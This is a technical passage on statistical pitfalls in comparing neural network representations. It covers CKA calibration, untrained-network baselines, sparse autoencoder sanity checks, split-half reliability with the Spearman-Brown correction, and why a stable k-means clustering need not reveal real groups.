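Debiasing can overcorrect if the researcher records only some of the units. Chun and colleagues show that the expected score is then roughly the true CKA divided by

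√((1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂))

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the numbers of recorded units. With 200 units from each of two perfectly aligned representations of effective dimension 300, debiased CKA would be about 0.40 instead of 1. They derive a further correction for this case. Neuroscientists can't avoid the problem, but someone studying a network can usually record the whole layer.

### Choosing the best of many layer pairs

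Two networks with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers. Researchers often compare all of them and report the highest score, because they don't know in advance which layers correspond. The highest of many chance scores is above their average, and the excess can grow with the number of pairs, though no faster than the square root of that number's logarithm. When Gröger and colleagues simulated pairs of networks whose layers were unrelated random numbers, the maximum CKA was higher with 128 layers than with 2.

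The solution is to make the same selection on the shuffled data. The researcher applies one shuffle to all layers of the second network, recomputes the 1,024 scores and keeps only the maximum. The researcher repeats this for 200 shuffles and computes the critical value from the 200 maxima and the observed one. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum leaves the selection uncorrected.

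The same rule covers other choices that depend on the results. A researcher who tries three values of k and reports the best result must also try all three on every shuffle and keep the best. Matching SAE features is also a selection, since each feature is paired with the most similar one in a large dictionary. Chance adds little similarity in this case. In a layer of 2,304 units, a random direction and its closest match among 73,728 other random directions have a cosine of about 0.09. The directions in a real dictionary are less evenly spread, which raises this value.

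### What calibration did to the evidence that models converge

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that networks approach a common representation of the world as they become more capable. Part of the evidence was that better language models scored as more similar to vision models. Each score was the maximum over layers, and better models tend to be wider and deeper.

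When Gröger and colleagues calibrated these maxima, the trend weakened considerably for linear CKA but held for the more local mutual nearest neighbors. It weakened even more for other global scores. The correlation with capability fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance and from 0.65 to −0.01 for debiased CKA. Global agreement survived calibration, since all 204 pairs of models still agreed more than chance would produce on both global and local scores, but the evidence that it grows with capability weakened.

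Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that responds only to distances between very close inputs. Its score was near 1 before calibration and near 0 afterwards. The models agree on which inputs are neighbors, but apparently not on how close those neighbors are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the global and local scores differ in what they compare as well as in scale. CKA uses the sizes of similarities, while mutual nearest neighbors uses only their order, so comparing the two scores does not by itself separate global from local structure.

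Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibration removed the global trend for the wrong reason. The chance value of CKA grows with effective dimension, so the maximum over shuffled layers tends to come from the layers with the highest effective dimension, even if the real match is in another layer. A model with one such layer gets a high critical value and therefore a low calibrated score. Among the LLaMA language models, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from properties of the individual models. When they fixed the layer in advance, at middle depth or at the end of the language model, the trend of calibrated CKA with model size kept its sign.

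The objection affects comparisons of how far different pairs of models exceed chance, but choosing the layers beforehand avoids the problem. The significance test is still valid, since a maximum above its critical value is unlikely to be chance. Whether the global geometry of models converges remains open until someone settles which procedure is right for this question.

Neighbor scores are hard to compare across evaluation sets of different sizes. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between vision and language models collapses on larger sets if k, the number of nearest neighbors compared, stays fixed. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this to scale. With ten times as many inputs, the ten nearest neighbors lie closer, so the score tests finer distinctions. When k grew in proportion to the number of inputs, the score stayed nearly stable with sentence encoders and the last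 layer of the vision models.

### Agreement inherited from the inputs

Shuffling also destroys any agreement that comes from the inputs themselves, so a calibrated score can be high without any learning. The early layers of an image network compute weighted sums of nearby pixels. Two photographs of a boat on blue water have similar pixels, so almost any weights will give them similar activations. Similarly, "The saw is in the shed" and "The hammer is in the shed" share five of their six words, so their activations, averaged over the words, will be similar in most networks, trained or not.

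In an extreme example from Chun and colleagues, two sets of units apply different random weights to the same inputs. With unlimited units, both sets preserve every similarity between inputs, and the true CKA is 1. Gröger and colleagues report a calibrated CKA of zero for unrelated random networks given the same Gaussian noise as input. These results can both hold because random weights preserve similarities poorly when there are few units relative to the effective dimension of the inputs. Natural images and sentences vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so unrelated random networks could still score above zero on them.

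Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, remove the part of each kernel that the inputs predict. They compute a kernel K⁰ from the raw inputs, such as the pixels, and find the multiple of it that best fits the network's kernel K:

α = Σ K⁰ᵢⱼKᵢⱼ / Σ (K⁰ᵢⱼ)²

corrected kernel = K − αK⁰

They do the same for the second network and compare the two corrected kernels. For CKA, they also remove the negative eigenvalues that the subtraction can create.

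One demonstration used 20 small photographs and the first layer of ResNet-18, an image network. Adding strong noise to every trained weight produced two random networks. Ordinary CKA was 0.99 between these two, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a copy trained further on similar images. The correction reversed the order, giving 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair.

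Cui and colleagues ran a larger test on 50 networks trained from scratch on small photographs. They compared each with a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and checked whether the score exceeded the range for pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, corrected CKA exceeded that range for all 50 networks. Ordinary CKA exceeded it for none of them or for 28 percent, depending on how the random networks were made. From the fifth block on, neither version exceeded it for more than 4 percent of the networks.

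This correction can remove too little agreement or too much. It can remove too little because it assumes that input similarity has a linear effect on the kernel and covers only the kind of similarity in K⁰. If K⁰ compares images pixel by pixel, for example, it misses a texture that two images share at different positions. For text, the researcher must decide whether K⁰ should count shared words, word order or sentence length. The correction can remove too much when input similarity overlaps with what the network has learned. If most animal photographs have a green background, color will predict part of what a network has learned about animals, and the regression will remove that part as well.

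The floor on agreement set by raw pixels matters less late in a network. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied the second-to-last layers of 162 vision models. They divided each model's kernel for 22,248 images into 50 dimensions and scored how well each dimension matched its counterparts in the other models, using shuffles to correct for chance. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Raw pixels, random noise and untrained networks all scored near the bottom of this range.

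### Networks that have learned nothing

An untrained network with the same architecture and inputs as the trained one can serve as a control for agreement that comes from the architecture or the inputs. The researcher doesn't have to decide which input similarities matter.

One version of this control compares a trained network with an untrained one. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) did this for three image networks and required the score to stay below 0.5. Debiased CKA passed easily, at 0.010 to 0.058. Bures similarity, another score for comparing representations, was 0.383 for one of the networks, and it was still between 0.264 and 0.294 when the inputs were shuffled. Trained networks with different architectures had Bures similarities of 0.478 to 0.595, which the paper did not treat as evidence of shared structure.

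A low score between a trained and an untrained network mainly shows that training changed the representation. To measure how much agreement arises without training, the researcher should compare two untrained networks, each with its own random weights. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that untrained versions of the language models Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 agreed more in their middle layers than the trained versions did, on both CKA and Procrustes distance. Agreement between the trained models on these scores is therefore no evidence that they learned the same thing.

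The trained networks may still have learned something in common. Training may have replaced similarities inherited from the input with others, only some of them shared, so the difference between trained and untrained scores is a poor estimate of how much the networks learned in common. Comparison with untrained networks can still support a more specific claim. The same study tested whether related items cluster together in the two models, and none of 20 tests on the untrained versions was significant.

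SAE features from untrained networks can also have sensible explanations, which people tend to treat as a reason to trust a feature. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model explained 100 features per SAE from examples that activated them, then used each explanation to judge whether the activating tokens were marked correctly in other examples. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. Scores were close to chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. In small models, the trained network scored clearly higher.

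The explanations for the random networks may have been correct. Even a random network turns the token "cat" into a fairly consistent vector, so an SAE can learn a feature that is correctly described as "the word cat". Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activate each feature, and found that features became less tied to single tokens in later layers of the trained models but not of the random ones. A feature that responds to one token could also reappear across networks even if none of them had learned it, so replication is more informative for features that depend on context.

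How the researcher randomizes the network affects the floor. Heap and colleagues tested both the models' starting weights and new weights drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and the redrawn versions behaved more like the trained models. In the larger test by Cui and colleagues, the two kinds of random network also gave different detection rates. If only one control is practical, redrawn weights are the stricter choice for SAEs. However, no untrained network can reveal agreement that comes from peculiarities of the training data. If two networks learned the same watermark or duplicated web page, their agreement will exceed this floor.

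In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomized part of the SAE instead. In one version, the decoder vectors stayed at their random starting values while the rest of the SAE trained. In another, the encoder vectors stayed fixed. In a third, the decoder vectors could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. These restricted SAEs scored close to ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), identifying known concepts with single features (0.69 against 0.72), and making targeted edits to the model's behavior (0.73 against 0.72).

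Korznikov and colleagues designed the third version because they noticed that decoder vectors in ordinary SAEs also stay near their starting values. This creates another floor for comparing dictionaries. If two SAEs start from the same random vectors, and each final vector has a cosine of 0.8 with its start, matched features will have a cosine of about 0.64 even if what the SAEs learned is unrelated. SAEs with different starting vectors don't have this built-in agreement.

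## Split-half checks within one trained network

Two clusterings or kernels can agree far better than chance and still depend on the particular sentences a researcher happened to use. A split-half check measures this dependence. A researcher can split four things, and each split tests something different.

| What to split | What differs between the halves | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The inputs themselves | Would another sample of inputs give the same clusters? |
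| Contexts of each concept | The sentences around the same words | Would other sentences give the same kernel? |
| Repeated stochastic runs | The random choices made during each run | Does the result depend on randomness in the running model? |
| Units | The units, with the same inputs | Does each half of the layer contain the same similarities? |

The third split applies only if the model's runs involve randomness, because otherwise the two halves would be identical. For example, a language model may sample some words before the researcher reads its activations. The researcher can then run every input 20 times, average ten runs in each half, and compare the two kernels.

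### Splitting inputs to test clusters

Suppose a researcher has a layer's representations of 10,000 sentences and wants to know whether k-means would find the same clusters in another sample.

1. Randomly set aside 2,000 sentences as common test items, and divide the other 8,000 into halves A and B.
2. Run the whole analysis on A, including any subtraction of means or selection of principal components.
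3. Run it again on B, without using anything learned from A.
4. Process the test items as in A and assign each one to the nearest center from A. Do the same for B.
5. Compute the ARI between these two groupings of the test items.
6. Repeat all the steps with, say, 100 new random splits, and report the median and range of the ARI.

The test items serve as the common set on which the ARI compares the two clusterings. Neither run used these items to fit its centers, so neither set of centers has adapted to their peculiarities.

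Agglomerative clustering doesn't produce centers to which new items can be assigned. A researcher can instead train one classifier to predict the cluster labels in A and another to predict those in B, then apply both to the test items. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) uses a version without a third set. It clusters 70 percent of the items, trains a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) on the resulting labels, and clusters the other 30 percent separately. It then computes the ARI between the classifier's predictions for that 30 percent and their own cluster labels. This version uses every item, but the classifier's mistakes lower the score even when the clusters agree.

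*Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* builds a consensus matrix from repeated splits to identify unstable items, which a single ARI cannot do. Each entry is the share of runs that put two items in the same cluster. Values near 0 or 1 indicate stable pairs, and values in between indicate items that change clusters between runs.

A low ARI may also come from the random starting centers. To check, the researcher can run k-means twice on half A with different analysis seeds and compare the results on the test items. If those two runs have an ARI of 0.95 while A and B have 0.60, the lower value comes from the choice of sentences. A high ARI does not prove that the clusters are separate groups, since k-means can cut one elongated cloud at the same place every time.

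### Splitting contexts to test a kernel

To test a kernel over a fixed set of concepts, the researcher randomly splits each word's 100 sentences into two halves of 50. Averaging each word's representations within a half gives one vector per word, and these vectors give one RDM per half. The split-half reliability is the correlation between the two RDMs, averaged over many random splits.

*Geometric Reliability of Neural Population Codes* (Raju, 2026) applies this design to recordings from mouse brains, with visual stimuli in place of words and repeated trials in place of sentences. The score can change with the number of neurons and trials, so a fair comparison between brain areas has to hold both constant. With 10 neurons and two trials per stimulus in each half, the average reliability was only 0.04. A comparison between layers of a network should likewise use the same number of sentences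 per word for every layer.

One correlation for the whole kernel can hide a problem with a single concept. If the sentences for "drill" are unusually varied, its distances to the other words may change from split to split while the rest of the kernel stays stable. Correlating each word's row of distances separately would reveal this, provided there are many more than six words.

### The Spearman-Brown correction

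The split-half correlation measures the reliability of kernels built from 50 sentences per word, but the researcher will report the kernel built from all 100, which is more reliable. The Spearman-Brown formula, from psychological testing, estimates how much more reliable the full kernel is.

Write each entry of a half's RDM as T + E. T is the value that unlimited sentences would give, and E is the error from using only 50. Across pairs of words, T has variance τ² and E has variance ε². If the errors in the two halves are unrelated to each other and to T, the halves have only T in common, and their correlation is

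r = τ² / (τ² + ε²)

Averaging the two halves leaves T unchanged but reduces the error variance to ε²/2. The reliability of the average is therefore

R = τ² / (τ² + ε²/2) = 2τ² / (2τ² + ε²)

Dividing the top and bottom by τ² + ε² gives

R = 2r / (1 + r)

For r = 0.60, R is 1.20 / 1.60 = 0.75. This is the expected correlation between two kernels, each computed from a separate set of 100 sentences per word. Reliability estimates like this one are used to calculate noise ceilings.

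For n times as much data, the formula becomes nr / (1 + (n − 1)r), which can help researchers decide how much data to collect. If 50 sentences per word give r = 0.60, a reliability of 0.90 requires n = 6, or 300 sentences per word.

The derivation assumes that the halves are parallel, meaning that they measure the same T and have uncorrelated errors of equal variance. *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula* (Ellis and Sijtsma, 2024) shows that the same-T and equal-variance conditions can be relaxed for long tests. If the items are drawn at random from a large pool and their errors are uncorrelated, reliability approaches 1 at the rate the formula gives, even when the items measure several different things. In the paper's simulations, the formula could predict too high a reliability for short tests with such mixed items. The added data must also resemble the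 original data, as *A Simple Model to Determine the Efficient Duration of Exams* notes for exam questions. A researcher who has 50 news sentences per word, for example, can't rely on the formula to predict the effect of adding 50 lines of poetry.

A kernel fits these assumptions only approximately, because the researcher averages representations rather than RDM entries. The squared distance between two noisy averages contains two kinds of error. One has a variance inversely proportional to the number of sentences, as the formula requires, but the other's variance falls faster, with the square of that number. When noise is large, the formula therefore tends to predict too little improvement. A researcher can test the formula on fewer sentences. If kernels from 25 sentences per word correlate at 0.43, kernels from 50 should correlate at about 0.60.

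### When not to use the correction

The formula does not apply to an ARI. It assumes that combining the two halves averages their results and so halves the error variance, but running k-means on all the data does not average the two groupings. In the six-word example with three clusters, two equally good solutions had an ARI of 0.32. The formula would raise this to 0.48, but adding sentences would not break the tie if the kernel kept its shape. With other data, the ARI might jump to 1 once the sample is large enough for k-means to find the right centers. To learn how agreement between clusterings depends on sample size, the researcher has to repeat the check at several sizes and report the size with each ARI.

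CKA and mutual nearest neighbors need the same caution, because neither is a correlation between two sums of signal and independent error. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* notes that the rationale for the formula covers only tests made up of items, although an earlier study found the formula a good approximation in a case the rationale doesn't cover. The formula's accuracy has to be checked for each new score.

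The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), can also give an impossible reliability when the correlation between halves is negative. For example, r = −0.60 gives −3. Kahveci, Bathke and Blechert (2024), in *Reaction-time task reliability is more accurately computed with permutation-based split-half correlations*, used 2r / (1 + |r|) instead, which gives −0.75. They also recommend averaging the correlations from all the random splits before applying the correction. If the reliability is still clearly negative after averaging, something is usually wrong with the data or the split.

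### Odd-even, first-second or random halves

*Methods to split cognitive task data for estimating split-half reliability* (Pronk, Molenaar and colleagues, 2021) compares several ways of splitting data from tasks in which people respond to hundreds of stimuli in a row. Each method was applied to the same data, and the table gives the resulting corrected reliabilities for three tasks.

| Split | Go/no-go | Implicit association | Stop signal |
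|---|---|---|---|
| First half against second half | 0.84 | not computable | 0.74 |
| Odd against even trials | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Odd against even, balanced by type of trial | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Average of 10,000 random splits | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

First-second splits gave low values because people learn or tire during a task. In the implicit association task, the first half also contained all the practice trials, so the second half had no data for part of the score. Odd-even splits balance early and late trials but can coincide with a pattern in the design. Two kinds of stimuli alternated in that task, so an odd-even split put one kind in each half until the researchers balanced them.

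A network with fixed weights doesn't change during testing, but its inputs often have an order that can affect the split. If a text collection stores books before computer code, splitting it into first and second halves compares books with code. An odd-even split compares questions with answers if the lines alternate between the two. Within single recording sessions, Raju found that agreement between RDMs was 0.027 higher on average when both halves mixed early and late trials than when the same trials were kept in separate blocks.

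Random splits avoid these patterns, but a single random split can give a misleading result by chance. The balanced odd-even split of the stop-signal task scored higher than 99 percent of the random splits. In a fourth task, which had low reliability, the uncorrected correlation ranged from −0.24 to 0.40 depending on the split, so someone who chose the split afterwards could have reported either value.

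The best default is therefore the average over many random splits, with known categories balanced between the halves. For the word "saw", this means that the two halves contain equal numbers of sentences about the tool and equal numbers about seeing. In simulations by Kahveci and colleagues, averaging over balanced random splits had no detectable bias and predicted the correlation with a repeated test better than unbalanced or odd-even splits. *A Unified World Model in Human Posterior Parietal Cortex* follows this practice, with 500 random splits balanced within each experimental condition.

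The number of splits needed depends on the data. In every condition Kahveci and colleagues simulated, 5,400 splits were enough to bring the average within 0.01 of its final value in 95 percent of cases. For a network, the researcher can add splits until the average settles. But more splits do not make up for too little data. With 30 participants and a predicted correlation between 0.25 and 0.50, the prediction was still off by 0.16 on average after 10,000 splits.

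### Splitting the units of a layer

In *Geometric Stability*, Raju randomly splits the units of a layer into two halves, keeps the inputs the same, and builds a cosine RDM of all the inputs from each half. The score is the Spearman correlation between the two RDMs, averaged over 30 random splits.

In the layer of four units, comparing units 1 and 3 with units 2 and 4 gives a score of 0.65, as does comparing units 1 and 4 with units 2 and 3. The remaining split, units 1 and 2 against units 3 and 4, has no score because "dog" has zero activation in units 3 and 4, and the cosine with a zero vector is undefined.

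The measurement is highly repeatable when only the random division of the units changes. Raju computed it twice for 15 image models on two sets of images, with different divisions each time. The two scores differed by 0.0047 on average and by 0.0142 at most. For 170 image models and three analysis seeds, the scores from any two seeds had a rank correlation of at least 0.993. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.75 percent of the score for the median model, and above 5 percent for only five models. Thirty divisions are therefore enough, but these tests don't show whether another set of images or another training run would give the same kernel.

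Splitting a layer's units into halves tests whether the layer stores the similarities between inputs redundantly. Raju generated a representation with 64 units from five underlying variables, with every unit carrying a mixture of all five, and it scored 0.903. Rotating the representation so that a few units carried nearly everything lowered the score to about zero, although the CKA between the two versions was 1. A low score therefore doesn't indicate that the kernel would change with new inputs. The DINOv2 image models had the lowest average score of 36 model families on one set of everyday photographs, but ranked second on a measure of how useful their representations are for classifying those photographs.

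A high score can be just as misleading if the researcher reads it as reliability, because units are correlated. Copying every unit in a layer ten times would add no information but would bring the score close to 1. All units also receive the same inputs. If the sentences for "horse" happen to be mostly about farm machinery, "horse" moves closer to the tools in both groups of units. These shared errors violate the main assumption of the Spearman-Brown correction.

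The unit split is useful when an analysis relies on only some of the units, as when a simple classifier is trained on a subset. Raju trained classifiers on random halves of each of the 170 models' units. Among models equally well suited to the task, classifier accuracy varied less from half to half in those with a higher score, on five of six sets of images.

### Leakage between halves

The same accident can also enter both halves of the inputs. Suppose the 100 sentences for each word come from ten templates, such as "I fed the ___ before work", with ten variations of each. Some templates suit animals better than tools, and this affects the kernel. Say the entries of each half's RDM have a variance of 0.2 from the words, 0.4 from the templates and 0.4 from the individual sentences.

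A random split puts every template in both halves, so the halves share the variance from words and templates. Their correlation is 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.60, or 0.75 after correction. If the researcher instead puts five whole templates in each half, the halves share only the variance from words. The variance from templates also doubles, because each half averages over five templates instead of ten. The correlation falls to 0.2 / 1.4 = 0.14, or 0.25 after correction. Both corrected figures are correct, but 0.75 is the reliability for new sentences from the same ten templates, while 0.25 is the reliability for ten new templates.

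The claim therefore determines whether to balance a property between the halves or separate it. A researcher should balance properties that would stay the same if someone repeated the study. If a property would change, items that share the same value of it should go in the same half. For a claim about English text in general, all sentences from one document, author or template belong in the same half. Near-duplicates do too, and a search for long shared strings of words can find many of them.

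Sampling with replacement creates leakage between the halves even if every sentence is unique. Each "half" is a random sample as large as the full dataset, in which some items appear several times and others not at all. With a large dataset, each sample contains about 63 percent of the items, and about 40 percent of all items appear in both samples. Pronk and colleagues recommended this method on theoretical grounds because it avoids the Spearman-Brown correction. Kahveci and colleagues later found in simulations that it always strongly overestimated reliability, because the same trials ended up in both halves.

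### A few extreme inputs

Agreement between the halves can also come from very few items. Suppose one of the six words is far from all the others, perhaps because the tokenizer breaks it into unusual pieces. Five of the 15 distances involve that word, and they will be the five largest in both halves. Even if the other ten distances are pure noise, the Spearman correlation between the halves will average 0.67, and the Pearson correlation can be close to 1.

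A few extreme items can also dominate a split-half check of clusters. If 20 of 2,000 test items have enormous activations, k-means with two clusters may separate those 20 from everything else in both halves. The ARI is then 1, even though the analysis has found no structure in the other 1,980. The researcher should look at the cluster sizes and repeat the check without the most extreme items. For a kernel, leaving out one concept at a time shows whether the correlation depends on any single one. Extreme inputs can dominate comparisons between training seeds too.

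### Choices made on all the data

A split-half check cannot test a choice that the researcher made using both halves. The usual example is the number of clusters. If someone tries every number from 2 to 20 on all 10,000 sentences and keeps the most convincing one, chance features of both halves have influenced that choice. The same problem arises if the researcher picks the number with the highest split-half ARI and then reports that ARI as the result. To avoid this, the researcher can fix the number in advance, choose it separately within each half, or choose it on one part of the data and run the check on another. The same goes for removing outliers and selecting a layer.

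Picking the best match for a dimension in another run can also inflate the correlation between the two, because some of their similarity may be coincidence. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) compared 32 runs with different seeds, each of which described objects by a set of dimensions. It used only the odd-numbered objects to find a dimension's counterpart in other runs, then computed the correlation with that counterpart on the even-numbered objects.

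Reusing data can greatly inflate a correlation. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) added meaningless text before test questions to see whether a language model's accuracy changed most on questions where it had been uncertain. When the measures of uncertainty and accuracy change both relied on the same 20 sampled answers per question without the added text, their rank correlation was 0.66. It fell to 0.21 when separate answers were used for each measure.

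### Why the training seed stays hidden

Every split described here uses one set of weights, so whatever the training seed contributed to them counts as agreement.

Suppose the entries of a kernel have a variance of 0.5 from structure that every training run would learn, 0.4 from structure specific to this run, and 0.1 from the choice of sentences. The split-half correlation is 0.9 because the halves share the first two parts. The correlation with a network trained from another seed is 0.5. Adding sentences would bring the split-half correlation closer to 1 but would not reduce the variance specific to this run.

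Unit splits have the same limit. Raju generated pairs of representations from unrelated random variables. Their unit-split scores averaged 0.70, so each had a consistent geometry across its own units, but the average CKA between the two representations in a pair was 0.001. In a separate experiment, 15 image networks trained from different seeds had an average unit-split score of 0.806, with a standard deviation of 0.008. The networks were thus almost equally redundant, but they could still have had 15 different kernels.

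## Why a stable clustering need not reveal separate groups

A split-half check can give a high ARI for data that contain no groups, because k-means may cut one continuous cloud of points in the same place every time. The problem is most serious when researchers use stability to choose the number of clusters, because they then treat the most repeatable number as the true one.

### Choosing the number of clusters by stability

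von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, describes the usual procedure.

1. Make many altered versions of the data, for example by drawing random subsamples or adding noise.
2. Divide each version into k clusters, for every k from 2 up to some maximum.
3. For each k, compute the average disagreement between the clusterings.
4. Choose the k with the least disagreement.

Testing for stability seems to avoid having to define a cluster. Suppose the data form four round groups at the corners of a square. With k = 4, k-means finds the same groups every time. With k = 2, it may separate left from right in one sample and top from bottom in the next. With k = 5, it has to split one of the groups, and which one it splits varies from sample to sample.

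The reasoning fails for less tidy data, such as three groups with two close together. K-means with k = 2 then merges the close pair in every large sample, so the result is stable but the number of clusters is wrong.

*A Sober Look on Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) explains why a stable clustering need not reveal separate groups. It studies an idealized k-means that always finds the centers with the smallest average squared distance from each item to its nearest center. As samples grow, the disagreement between their clusterings falls to zero if one set of centers is best for the whole population, but some disagreement always remains if several sets tie for best. This holds whether or not the data fall into groups. When one set is best, the centers computed from any large sample lie close to it, so two large samples produce almost the same boundaries. Ties usually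 come from symmetry, and von Luxburg points out that natural data are rarely perfectly symmetric. The idealized algorithm is therefore stable for almost any k, given enough data.

### A stable cut through evenly spread points

If n points are spread uniformly from 0 to 1, the best centers for two clusters are 0.25 and 0.75, and the boundary lies midway between them at 0.5.

In a sample, each center is the mean of about n/2 points spread over a width of 0.5. These points have a variance of 1/48, so each center has an error variance of 1/(24n). The cut is the midpoint between the centers, so these errors move it by half their sum. But moving the cut also changes which points belong to each cluster, which moves both centers by half as much in the same direction. When k-means converges, this feedback has doubled the original shift, so the cut has moved by the sum of the two errors, with variance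 1/(12n) and standard deviation 0.29/√n.

For n = 1,000 the standard deviation is 0.009. The cuts from two independent halves are about 0.01 apart on average, so they assign about 1 percent of items differently. The table compares this case with four others, calculated the same way.

| Data | Points per half | Clusters | Items that change cluster | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1,000 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.96 |
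| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 10,000 | 2 | 0.3% | 0.99 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1,000 | 3 | 3.0% | 0.92 |
| Normal distribution (bell curve) | 1,000 | 2 | 2.4% | 0.91 |
| Uniform, but with no points between 0.4 and 0.6 | 1,000 | 2 | 0% | 1.00 |

Only the last row has separate groups, yet every ARI is above 0.9. More data raises the ARI of the meaningless cut. A researcher who used ARI to choose between k = 2 and k = 3 on the uniform points would choose two clusters, because fewer boundaries leave less room for disagreement.

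The normal distribution scores lower than the uniform one because its cut passes through the densest part of the data, where a small shift reassigns many points. Shamir and Tishby, whose results von Luxburg summarizes, showed that disagreement shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size, and that its level also depends on how many points lie near the boundaries. Comparisons of stability therefore need equal sample sizes. Instability suggests that a boundary runs through a dense region, but stability doesn't rule this out, since Ben-David and von Luxburg constructed stable clusterings with such boundaries.

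### Real groups that look unstable

The opposite error, in which real groups give an unstable clustering, occurs when the groups are arranged symmetrically and k is wrong. If three equal, well-separated groups lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle and k is 2, k-means must merge two of them, and all three possible pairs are equally good. Two samples will produce different merges two times in three, and the ARI between them is then 0.10. The average ARI, including the cases where the merges match, is only 0.40. With k set to 3, the ARI is 1. A low score at one value of k is therefore weak evidence that the data contain no groups.

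Ordinary k-means can also be unstable because its random starting centers can lead it to a suboptimal solution. Suppose there are two well-separated groups and k = 3. If each group receives at least one starting center, one group receives two and ends up split. In the simple case that von Luxburg describes, about half the runs split the first group and half split the second, even with unlimited data.

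Such jumps between solutions can be informative, since they tend to occur when k is too large. Von Luxburg expects them to affect stability more than small shifts of the boundaries do. Mourer, Lebbah and colleagues (2020), in *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off*, expect the reverse in current practice, because researchers usually start with well-spread centers and keep the best of many runs, which makes k-means nearly deterministic. Resampling a large dataset then gives almost perfect agreement for nearly any k.

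The number of restarts can therefore change the conclusion, so a report should state how many were used. The theory also assumes a small number of clusters, around 10 rather than 100 according to von Luxburg, so it is of little help when dividing a language model's activations into several hundred.

### Comparing with data that have no clusters

To learn how much stability to expect without groups, a researcher can run the same check on artificial data.

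1. Generate a reference dataset without clusters, with as many items and units as the real one.
2. Run the whole split-half check on it, with the same k and the same number of restarts.
3. Repeat this for, say, 200 reference datasets.
4. Compute a p-value from the reference ARIs, in the same way as from shuffled scores.

Shuffling the cluster labels is no substitute for a uniform reference. Shuffled labels give an ARI near 0, which makes the 0.96 for uniform points look high, but a uniform reference also gives 0.96.

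The difficult step is choosing the reference. Von Luxburg lists two options: drawing points uniformly over the range of the data, or scrambling each dimension separately across the items. Scrambling keeps each unit's values but destroys the correlations between units. If the real representations form one cloud stretched in a single direction, k-means cuts across the long axis every time. Scrambling can make the cloud much rounder, leaving no preferred direction for the cut. The real data would then cluster more stably than the reference only because their units are correlated.

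A multivariate normal reference with the same means and covariances as the real data avoids this problem, but its shape still affects the comparison. In the table, the uniform points score 0.96 and the normal ones 0.91, so uniform data would score higher than a normal reference despite containing no groups. It is safer to try several distributions without clusters and require the real ARI to exceed all of their scores. Von Luxburg adds that correcting stability scores often had no effect in her experience, though she had not studied this systematically.

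### Prediction strength and per-cluster stability

An overall ARI can hide one bad cluster among several good ones. Tibshirani and Walther addressed this in *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength* (2005). The researcher clusters halves A and B separately, then assigns the items of B to the nearest centers from A. For each cluster in B, the researcher computes the share of its pairs of items that A's centers also put together. The prediction strength is the lowest of these shares:

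prediction strength = minimum over clusters in B of (pairs kept together by A's centers / all pairs in the cluster)

Tibshirani and Walther suggest choosing the largest k with a score above 0.8 to 0.9.

*Cluster-wise Assessment of Cluster Stability* (Hennig, 2007) describes a way to score the stability of each cluster separately. The researcher resamples the data many times, clusters each sample, and finds the new cluster with the highest Jaccard similarity to each original one. Each original cluster's score is its average similarity across the samples, and a common guideline is that it should be at least 0.75. If a layer represents tools far from all other words, but the clustering divides those other words arbitrarily, the tool cluster can score well while the others fall below 0.75.

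Both methods can identify weak clusters, but neither can show that there are no groups. For the uniform points with 1,000 per half, one cluster in B has about 10 of its 500 items on the wrong side of A's cut. The prediction strength is about 0.96, and the Jaccard similarity of each cluster is about 0.98. Both scores pass easily, so they also need to be compared with scores from data without clusters.

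A classifier can also predict cluster labels accurately when the data has no separate groups. *A Practical Guide to Identifying Robust Clusters in Neuroimaging Data* (Nakuci and Rahnev, 2025) suggests accuracy above roughly 70 percent as a sign of robust clusters, depending on the data and the number of clusters. In its brain-scan example, a classifier trained on one half of the data predicted the cluster labels in the other half with 78.9 percent accuracy. For uniformly distributed points cut into three clusters, the equivalent figure would be about 97 percent. The paper's comparison with permuted labels doesn't show that the groups are separate, because the cluster labels of uniform points are also far easier to predict than random labels.

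### Looking for stable partitions inside each cluster

Mourer and colleagues propose a stricter definition, in which a good clustering is stable and none of its clusters has a stable partition of its own. They test both conditions by adding noise, because resampling large datasets provides little information.

1. Scale each variable to mean 0 and variance 1, and cluster the data into k clusters.
2. Add random noise, cluster again, and compute the ARI with the original clustering. The average over several noisy versions is the between-cluster stability.
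3. Divide each original cluster into smaller clusters, for several choices of their number, and measure the stability of these divisions in the same way. The average, weighted by cluster size, is the within-cluster stability.
4. Subtract the within-cluster stability from the between-cluster stability.
5. Repeat with increasing noise, until a single cluster scores best, and combine the results for each k by taking the mean or the maximum.

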